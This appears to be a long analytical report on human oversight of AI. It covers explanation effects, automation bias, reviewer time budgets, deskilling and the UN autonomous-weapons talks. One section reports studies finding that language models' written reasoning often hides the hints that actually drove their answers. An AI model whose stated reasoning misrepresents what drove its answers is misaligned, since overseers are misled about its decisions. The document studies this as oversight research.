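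Professionals don't clearly do better. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided and 15.7 days with the AI's estimate. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a group. The clinicians also responded to the explanations very differently. One went from agreeing with the model about half the time to agreeing almost always, another became more sceptical, and some made larger errors than before.

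A review with a more favourable result, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found that explainable AI improved diagnosis in 23 of 34 studies. But some of these gains may come from the AI's answer rather than its explanation. In one of the studies, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when doctors had AI assistance with explanations, but that increase combines the effects of the answer and the explanation.

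Some designs look more promising than an explanation that argues only for the AI's answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave five groups of 25 people hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw only the answer judged its correctness accurately 53.8% of the time, slightly better than chance. Those who read arguments both for and against the answer reached 60.4%. Those who read the model's full reasoning were equally accurate, but they accepted more answers overall, while the two-sided arguments made people more selective.

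Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations create false trust, but their figures support this less clearly than they suggest. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3%. It was lowest with the two-sided format, at 40.9%, which is an encouraging but modest improvement.

Designers can also keep the human's judgement separate from the machine's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed data from expert dermatologists, who did no better with explained advice than with plain advice. Combining independent human and AI judgements, with a tiebreak where they differed, raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. This gives designers a reason to record the reviewer's own view before displaying the recommendation, at least where there is time.

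### Does a language model's stated reasoning reflect what drove its answer?

Language models can easily produce explanations. Many write out a "chain of thought", a series of reasoning steps, before they answer, and users naturally read these steps as an account of how the model reached its conclusion. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines such an account as faithful only if it identifies all the factors that caused the answer and correctly describes how they relate. An explanation can be persuasive, and even correct about the subject, without being faithful.

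*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives three tests for faithful reasoning. The reasoning must determine the answer (sufficiency), contain everything in the user's request that affected the answer (completeness), and change the answer when altered (necessity). A model fails the necessity test if it gets its answer directly from the request, without using the reasoning it writes.

Researchers often look for such shortcuts by planting a hint in a question, such as a suggestion that one option is correct. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful account should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Planted hints are artificial, but *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that found frequent unfaithfulness in natural settings too.

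*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. It also cites a 2026 finding that models sometimes keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A chain of thought may therefore be a better guide on a hard problem than on a routine one. This would limit its value for checking automated decisions about people, many of which are routine.

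Users may not see the original reasoning in any case because, as Palod and colleagues point out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic display what seem to be summaries of it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six ways of displaying reasoning with 50 people, including some examples with a deliberate error. Participants preferred formats that divided the work into plans or smaller problems, but they were better at finding the errors in plain step-by-step text. A company that chose its display by user preference would therefore probably choose wrongly.

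How much an explanation's unfaithfulness matters depends on what the reader is checking. A reader can test each step of a logical argument whether or not the model reasoned that way, but a reader checking for discrimination needs to know the actual cause. If a program rejects a 58-year-old and cites her lack of recent experience, that reason may be true and relevant, but the program may still have rejected her because of her age. Amoroso and Tamburrini ask for an account of why the machine proposes an action, which a plausible justification composed for the reader does not provide. Developers can test for the real cause more directly by changing only the applicant's age and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

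### A hiring system as an example

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a system that fails on most of these points. Job applicants record answers to set questions on video. Software trained on videos of current employees and their annual reviews then scores the applicants on traits such as creativity, based on their expressions, words and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, and the system lists the applicants who go through. Applicants never see their scores, and nobody receives an explanation of them.

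Their four properties are meant to help engineers correct such a design:

1. The system has an explicit moral operational design domain and stays inside it.
2. The people and the software have compatible representations of the task, the setting and each other's abilities.
3. The people have the ability and authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the software does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

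The moral operational design domain extends the car makers' idea from what a system can do to what it ought to do. The hiring software can score anyone from their face and voice, but its moral domain might exclude applicants whose facial paralysis makes their expressions misleading, or jobs unlike those of the employees in the original videos. To define that domain, the employer would have to consult both applicants, who may want control over how they present themselves, and managers, who may want less discrimination or a larger pool of applicants.

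The second property requires agreement about what the scores mean. If a manager thinks "teamwork" means helping colleagues but the software has learned to score smiling, they are not assessing the same thing. The third requires that the manager have the reasons for a score, and time to consider them, before she signs. Under the fourth, whoever sets the pass mark should know that this decision rejects people, and anyone who later investigates a rejection should be able to find out who set the mark, who chose the training videos and why.

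Calvert reaches a longer list by comparing work on defence, driving and healthcare with related ideas such as certification. Two of his nine principles are the tracking and tracing conditions. The other seven ask an organisation to:

- distinguish the people who operate a system from those who influence it at a distance, such as designers and regulators;
- consider the whole system, including its institutions, and not only the software;
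- evaluate the system in use as well as designing it well;
- keep updating both the technology and the people;
- involve a broad range of those with a stake in it;
- make clear how human and machine divide the work; and
- build in redundancy, so that one failure is not catastrophic.

Redundancy is his main addition, since he found no place for it in existing theories of meaningful human control. In the hiring system, it could be a second assessor who sees the application but not the score. Evaluation and updating would mean checking each year whether the applicants who passed did well. The employer would also follow up some of those who failed, since otherwise it would learn nothing about the good applicants it lost.

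Both lists are more useful for finding a missing safeguard than for deciding whether a safeguard is good enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that their properties come in degrees and that how much of each is sufficient depends on the setting. However, an employer can at least calculate how much time reviewers need.

### A time budget

Suppose the software makes 3,000 recommendations a week and the employer promises that a person reviews each one. It has five reviewers, each with 30 hours a week for the task. The time per case is

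(5 × 30 × 60) ÷ 3,000 = 3 minutes.

In that time a reviewer has to open the file, read the explanation, look at the evidence, decide and record why. If the interview lasts 15 minutes, she can't watch it and can only check whether the explanation sounds reasonable. The experiments suggest that this is when people are most likely to accept the machine's errors. A longer explanation could make this worse. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down without making them more accurate.

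The average also overstates the time reviewers have on busy days, because work arrives unevenly. If 1,200 of the recommendations come in on Monday and have to go out that day, and each reviewer has six hours, the time for each recommendation falls to a minute and a half.

A proper review might take 20 minutes, 15 for the video and five for the decision. The employer would need 1,000 hours a week, or 34 reviewers, to review every case this way. Its present staff could review 450 cases a week. Alternatively, they could give about 315 applicants, roughly one in ten, the full 20 minutes and the rest one minute each.

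The employer then has to decide which applicants a person will review. If the software refers only low-confidence cases, its high-confidence mistakes will go unreviewed. Some of the review places should therefore go to a random sample, and some to applicants who contest the result. Reviewers should spend more time on rejections than on passes, because a later interview can correct a mistaken pass, but an applicant who is wrongly rejected won't get an interview.

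Designers can make the system limit how many recommendations it releases to each reviewer in a day and hold the rest. An employer that finds this too slow can hire more reviewers or narrow the software's task. If it does neither, its reviewers are checking only a sample of cases, and it shouldn't tell applicants that a person decided every one.

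## Do trained humans catch the machine's errors?

A reviewer with 20 minutes for each job applicant has time to disagree with the hiring software, but she may still not notice when it is wrong. Noticing errors is partly a skill, so training is the second ancillary obligation. Experiments can test whether the training works.

### What training should teach

In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Boardman and McNeish say that everyone who deploys or uses a system should understand its behaviours, capabilities and limitations. For the hiring software, the known limits would include any groups of applicants whose scores were unreliable in tests. Other limits are likely, given how developers built the system, but untested. For example, software that learned from videos of office staff may do badly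 with applicants for warehouse jobs. Reviewers also need to know what degrades the software's performance, such as a poor microphone or a weak internet connection.

People who know all this can still follow the machine when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which she overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Training has to cover both, since a reviewer who has learned to question every warning may still relax when there is none.

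*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training people on cases where the machine's answer is known to be wrong. Reviewers get practice disagreeing with the machine, and if the trainer tells them which errors they missed, they can learn what kinds they tend to miss. The book also recommends that overriding the machine not harm reviewers' careers. An employer that judges reviewers by how many files they close gives them a reason to ignore their training.

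Some people also need to learn what oversight involves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants had to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most of them simply graded the tests themselves and compared the results. Participants later suggested concentrating on cases where the AI was more likely to be wrong or where an error mattered most, such as a test that a student had narrowly failed.

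Choosing cases by risk is a better use of three minutes per case, but judging a case before seeing the machine's answer makes reviewers more independent. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own view became noticeably more likely to defer to it. Training could teach reviewers to first choose cases by risk and then judge each one independently.

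### How strong is automation bias?

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, appraises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from a new AI system. The advice was right for the first 10, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

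Good advice presumably raised the first figure in each pair, so only part of this gap is harm. Sánchez adds that the error rate was far higher than in systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment shows that experts can be misled, but it doesn't measure how often this happens at work.

A smaller study that Sánchez reviews found omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

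Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a much lower rate of commission errors. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases its wrong advice led experts to change an assessment they had initially got right. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

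The 7% is in line with older research. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2012 review that found rates of 6% to 11% across several medical fields, and a 2017 meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some reason to think that experiments exaggerate automation bias. Nine of the studies it collected found the bias and four didn't. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the machine's output.

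Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in the Loop* that paying people to be accurate had no consistent effect on how well they checked an AI's work. Their 2,784 online participants checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and this extra work made them accept more errors. People who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably than people who favoured it.

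This doesn't refute the survey's explanation, because a small bonus is a poor substitute for a doctor's concern for her patient. But it does suggest that employers would do better to require a short reason whether a reviewer accepts or overrules the software's decision. Requiring a justification only when she overrules it makes agreeing easier.

### Does training reduce it?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one of the few randomised trials of people with substantial training. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three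 of the six recommendations.

Physicians who received only sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Consulting the AI was voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Twenty hours of training didn't fully protect these physicians from flawed advice. But as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial couldn't measure how many errors the training prevented, if any. To find out, researchers would have to give the same flawed advice to trained and untrained physicians.

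Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested an addition to training in a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which again contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating supplied by three other language models, with a green, amber or red light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

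This is good evidence that warnings can help, though it isn't clear how much the general accuracy figure contributed, because the same physicians saw both. The coloured light is closer to design than to training, since it shows the physician which recommendations to doubt. If all the models share a misconception, the light will be green and the physician may trust the error more. The result supports giving reviewers specific warnings, but it doesn't show that they became better at finding errors themselves.

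### People and machines together

A reviewer can also reverse correct answers, so the number of errors she catches measures only part of her effect. Studies that compare a human-AI team with the human alone and the AI alone measure the net effect.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI, combining 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But in the 171 results that also allowed a comparison with AI alone, people with AI did worse, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. The results varied widely, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular use.

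The same researchers had found this pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the earlier result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI at the task, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better than the people alone. When the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. If this still holds, human review will become harmful in more uses as AI overtakes people, at least if accuracy is all that matters.

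Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, help explain why. They compared the answers of more than 420 people with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions that ranged from general knowledge to detecting deception. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Even a perfect method of choosing between the two answers could therefore have added at most 8.9 percentage points to the AI's accuracy of 68.9%. The best available method, which compared the people's confidence with the AI's, added 0.4 points.

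Xu and colleagues then showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for questions on which it had low confidence. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. But the improvement came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions, and accuracy did not improve significantly where the AI was wrong. This is discouraging for anyone who wants human review to be a fail-safe, though the suggestions are useful to someone who wants help with a question.

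There are exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and they improved on their own unaided scores even on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gain may be smaller with current ones. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the studies might explain this. A reviewer who only accepts or rejects finished answers has no part of the task to herself, which may be one reason review does worse than other kinds of collaboration.

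### When review adds more errors than it removes

People don't always act on the errors they notice, but the earlier test of whether a supervisor reduces errors assumes that every error she catches is removed. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They flagged 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was right.

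The test should therefore use *d*, the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects, in place of the share she catches. With *e* still the machine's error rate and *f* the share of its right answers that she wrongly overturns, review helps only if

*ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose a machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 3% of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but also overturns 2% of its correct answers. She fixes 120 of the 300 errors and introduces 194 new ones among the 9,700 correct answers. The total number of errors therefore rises from 300 to 374, even though she accepts 98% of the machine's correct answers.

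The next table keeps the same reviewer and changes only the machine.

| Machine's error rate | Errors fixed | Errors added | Change in total | Review helps only if *f* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 180 | 220 fewer | 4.4% |
| 3% | 120 | 194 | 74 more | 1.2% |
| 1% | 40 | 198 | 158 more | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 200 | 196 more | 0.04% |

Rearranging the inequality gives the error rate above which a reviewer is useful:

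*e* > *f* / (*d* + *f*).

For this reviewer it is about 4.8%. If the experts in *EduPanel* had changed exactly the ratings they flagged, and every change to a wrong rating had corrected it, they would have helped only if the AI was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

At an error rate of 1%, the reviewer would add more errors than she removed even if she caught all 100, because she also overturns 198 right answers. Training that only makes people more suspicious could therefore increase errors. With a very accurate machine, reviewers mainly need to learn when to leave its answers alone.

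The formula counts all errors equally. In the example with an error rate of 3%, review is still worthwhile if the errors the reviewer fixes are, on average, more than about 1.6 times as serious as those she adds. This could easily be true if she catches missed cancers but also causes some unnecessary follow-up tests. At an error rate of 0.1%, the errors she fixes would have to be about 50 times as serious.

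It also assumes that she reviews everything. Suppose half of the 300 errors fall within 500 cases that the employer can identify in advance, perhaps because the recordings are poor. The machine gets 30% of those cases wrong. If the reviewer checks only those cases, she fixes 60 errors and adds seven. Selective review can therefore work even when reviewing everything fails, but only if the employer can reliably identify which cases to check. The AI's own confidence may not be a reliable guide, since Xu and colleagues found that their model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

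A reviewer's *d* and *f* can change with working conditions. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and something similar may happen when errors become so rare that a reviewer stops expecting them. An employer should measure both during normal work by mixing in cases with known answers. A reviewer who fails the test may still be needed to answer for the decision or to consider the person it affects, but her employer can't justify the review as a way to prevent errors.

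### Losing the skill to check

Even a good reviewer may get worse if she rarely works without the machine. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) points out that people who judge well only while an assistant is present are the least able to tell when it is wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

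This looks like a rapid loss of skill, but the study was observational. Zhou notes that the patients in the two periods differed, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which could affect how much they found. The decline remained after statistical adjustment for some of the differences, but the adjustment couldn't account for unmeasured ones.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors found them in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% after. Once the researchers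 had adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly differently after the AI period than before it.

The Norwegian trial used doctors as their own controls, but it wasn't randomised either and was too small to rule out a modest loss of skill. It also counted larger polyps of any kind, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. Together, the two studies give reasonable grounds for concern about skill loss but don't establish it.

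The concern may be greater for people who never learn to do the task alone, though the limited evidence from colonoscopy is encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that early training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. An employer can guard against both problems by having reviewers do some cases unaided and checking the results. Sánchez proposes such audits, as well as monitoring how often clinicians override the system, but says researchers still have to validate both as measures of safety.

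### Blame for errors that reviewers could not prevent

If people miss many of a machine's errors even after training, a rule that puts them in charge may do little except determine who gets blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers. Boardman and McNeish use her term for people whom an organisation includes mainly to satisfy a policy and who have little or no real power over the outcome.

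Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued that laws and policies requiring human oversight rely on an ability people mostly lack, and so make flawed systems seem legitimate without making them safer. The more recent experiments support his view that nobody should assume oversight works, but they don't fully support his pessimism, since people do catch some errors and warnings can help them catch more.

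Sánchez observes that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, and for disregarding available information if she rejects a right one. She could be blamed for either choice, even though she had no good way to tell whether the recommendation was right.

One reply is that this objection applies to unfair blame, not to human review. The rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, or authority exceed ability, already forbids holding people responsible for what they can't control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds organisational conditions, including that reviewers know they may override the system and are shown its limits when they decide.

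Measuring *d* makes this reply more concrete. Suppose an employer's own tests show that its trained reviewers correct 40% of the software's errors. The employer then knows in advance that they will let through 180 of every 300 errors. If one of those errors harms someone, the employer should answer for it, because it chose to run the system knowing this rate and the reviewer has usually done no worse than it expected. The reviewer remains responsible for carelessness, such as approving files she hasn't opened.

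Green's own remedy is to make institutions show that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it to justify using an algorithm. This seems the stronger protection, because an employer that has to publish a poor detection rate can't easily present its reviewers as the safeguard. Neither reply helps much where the law still holds whoever signed the decision responsible. Employers also have little reason to measure a detection rate that could be used against them, so regulators would probably have to require the tests.

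### Judgement that the machine has shaped

The objections so far assume that reviewers have their own standards and sometimes fail to apply them. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, argues that working with the system changes the standards themselves. She rejects the common view that a weapon is a neutral tool. A targeting system determines which objects appear on the screen, how they are labelled and how urgent they seem, so operators start to reason in the system's terms before making any decision.

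Schwarz describes three limits on such an operator. People who work with computers tend to fall back on quick, automatic reasoning and to treat the machine as the expert. They can't easily tell what its data leave out, especially things that are hard to express as data, such as friendship or culture. And the system works so fast that they have little time for moral reflection. She fears that soldiers who make decisions about killing in this way will gradually lose the capacity to feel the weight of those decisions, a loss she calls a de-skilling of moral faculties.

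She concedes that training and long experience with a particular system might overcome the first limit. But AI systems need frequent updates, so an operator may never form an accurate idea of how the system behaves. A training course on a system's known errors goes out of date once developers fix some of them and introduce others.

Armies and employers can respond by treating an update as a new system, testing it again and explaining it to users before anyone relies on it. That would be slow and expensive, and they would face strong pressure to skip it for small changes. They could also make some decisions earlier, when nobody has to keep pace with the machine. Boardman and McNeish suggest that people set limits on a system's behaviour in advance when supervising it in real time isn't feasible. This deals with the problem of speed but only partly answers Schwarz, because software may also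 shape how planners see the world.

Another reply is that human advisers shape our judgement too. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Armies have always taught soldiers how to see a battlefield. Schwarz would answer that an operator usually knows something about her commander's background and biases, and so can judge when to challenge an order, but knows much less about an opaque system. This difference is real but one of degree, and good design and training could reduce it.

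Her claim about moral de-skilling is harder to assess. The colonoscopy studies measure whether doctors can still find growths, which is weak evidence about whether soldiers still hesitate to kill. Tests with known answers can't settle the question either, because the people who write the answers may have come to share the system's assumptions. A better test would give the same cases to officers who use the system every day and officers who never see its output, then compare the two groups' reasons as well as their decisions.

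## How is the requirement applied to weapons?

Testing officers' judgement and retraining them after every software update take time and money, and an army at war will be tempted to skip both unless it is required to do them. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a treaty to impose that requirement. Most governments at the UN talks on autonomous weapons also want binding rules, but as of December 2026 there is no treaty. Armies must follow the general law of war and whatever policies their governments adopt.

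The treaty that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose would open with a general provision requiring meaningful human control over all weapon systems. Three further parts would specify what that provision requires. The part on control in use contains the primary obligations, including the default that a human chooses the target, and the parts on training and control by design contain the ancillary ones. They expected states to have the most trouble agreeing on control in use, and the talks have gone much as they predicted.

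### The Red Cross's prohibitions and limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, starts from the weapon rather than the human's role. Its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), defines an autonomous weapon in the usual way, as one that strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. Such a weapon need not use AI, and the ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated examples.

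The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, and those whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. States would restrict all other autonomous weapons by limiting their types of target and the duration, area and scale of their operation. Armies could use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and a human would have to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

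The argument for these limits starts from the law of war, which requires people to judge whether each attack is lawful and doesn't let them delegate that judgement to a machine. But someone who launches an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. The ICRC concludes that the commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. Nobody can do this for a weapon that roams a city for a day, but it becomes possible if the area is small, the time is short and the targets are of a kind whose legal status doesn't change.

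The last condition explains why the ICRC would confine these weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts these with a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them and is protected once it returns to its usual route, but it looks the same to a sensor throughout.

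Amoroso and Tamburrini objected that the ICRC's 2021 proposals lacked a restrictive default. The objection seems a little overstated, because the ICRC's limits apply to every autonomous weapon it would not ban. The two positions differ more in what they require the human to do. A supervised Harpy that searched an empty stretch of desert for 20 minutes could probably satisfy the ICRC, but Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would still require a person to choose which radar it attacks.

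They also took the ban on targeting people to mean that a human must choose each human target, at L1 or L2 on the weapons ladder. The ICRC's definition suggests a weaker rule. A weapon that needs human approval for each target, as at L3, does not select and attack without human intervention, so it is not autonomous and the ban does not apply to it. The ICRC's paper also leaves out decision-support systems, software that advises people on targets. An army could comply with both prohibitions and still have officers approve a computer's list of people to kill.

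### Reviews by each state

States could also rely on the weapons reviews that many of them must already carry out. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which gave the campaign group its name, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Switzerland proposed building on these reviews in what it called a "compliance-based approach", and according to Amoroso and Tamburrini the idea won wide support among military powers.

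A good review could enforce ancillary obligations before an army buys the weapon, when enforcement is most useful. Reviewers could reject a display that shows an operator a target without showing why the software proposed it. But each state sets its own criteria, outsiders rarely see the results, and some states are not parties to the protocol. Two armies could review the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions without having to explain them to each other.

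### What the Geneva draft asks for

The UN talks are held by a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. The group worked from a draft that he revised during the talks. The 18 December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is necessary to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. It can be compared part by part with Amoroso and Tamburrini's treaty.

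| | Amoroso and Tamburrini's treaty | Geneva draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control in use | A human chooses the target unless states have agreed on an exception | A human assesses the legal obligations; users limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks |
| Training | Personnel learn the system's established and likely limits | Personnel learn the system's capabilities and limitations; states take steps against automation bias |
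| Control by design | The system presents its data understandably and gives reasons for its proposals | The interface is understandable; the system can't significantly change its mission by itself; users can deactivate it, or it disables itself |

The two documents are fairly close on training and design but differ in kind on control in use, because the draft does not reserve the choice, approval or veto of a target for anyone. The weapons it covers attack without an operator's intervention, so people have to exercise most of the control it calls for before an attack. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, In den Bosch had asked states whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control earlier and less directly.

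The draft's measures are closer to the second answer. Under one measure, for example, states should ensure that users can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy or disable itself. An army could meet that measure with a weapon that nobody can recall, provided it switches itself off after an hour. Wood would accept such a weapon, but it is L5 on the weapons ladder, a level that Amoroso and Tamburrini almost always exclude.

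The draft's measures for securing human control are also weakly worded. It says only that states "should" take them, whereas it flatly prohibits some uses, such as attacks on civilians, that the law of war already forbids. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the draft calls for human control without banning systems that inherently lack it. It also criticised the removal of a requirement that a weapon's effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to its users.

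Those four properties returned in the draft report that the group considered in the summer, although there they concerned the weapon's operation and functioning. The ICRC welcomed this in August, but objected that the draft did not ban weapons that target people and no longer included an earlier restriction to military objectives by nature. It proposed adding the ban and restoring the restriction.

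The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after a final week of hard bargaining. At a preparatory meeting for the review conference the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs (transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

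One change made the central phrase "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer qualifies "control". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but told the group it could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

The definition became more precise. A few hours before the adoption, in den Bosch read out how the group understood it, according to a United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A system is not covered merely because it attacks a "specific group of targets" that people have themselves identified, such as a particular formation, but it is covered if people specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw almost exactly this distinction between a salvo fired at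 one line of tanks and a Brimstone missile searching a kill box. States have therefore agreed, at least provisionally, on where human selection of targets ends, but not that anything beyond that point is forbidden.

### Who opposes binding rules, and why

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the September report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts more than 70 states that had already said much the same of the expert group's work. Seven of these states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol at the November review conference, which ended without a mandate to negotiate one.

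Russia holds that the law of war already applies in full to weapons that use AI. It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for further prohibitions, and that such weapons could reduce the harm war does. It accepts that human control is important for compliance but would leave the "specific forms and methods" of that control to each state. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions.

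Türkiye joined the consensus in September on conditions that show how little the report commits anyone to. It said it understood the references to control and human judgment as setting no legal standard beyond existing law and not requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, according to the United Nations transcript.

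Russia is right that existing law covers these weapons, and nobody at the talks seriously disputes it. But the law contains so little detail about how a person must exercise control that governments can sincerely disagree. If each state decides for itself, Austria might judge that a commander broke the law by sending a weapon into a crowded area for several hours, while his own government judges that he complied. A treaty could settle such cases, but it might not if negotiators wrote the September language into it unchanged, because each government could then keep its own interpretation of "control".

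Switzerland's ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the November conference, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would not resolve the outstanding issues. The experts will now draft an instrument, which they did not have to do before, but the states that objected to binding rules in November can object again when the draft is finished.

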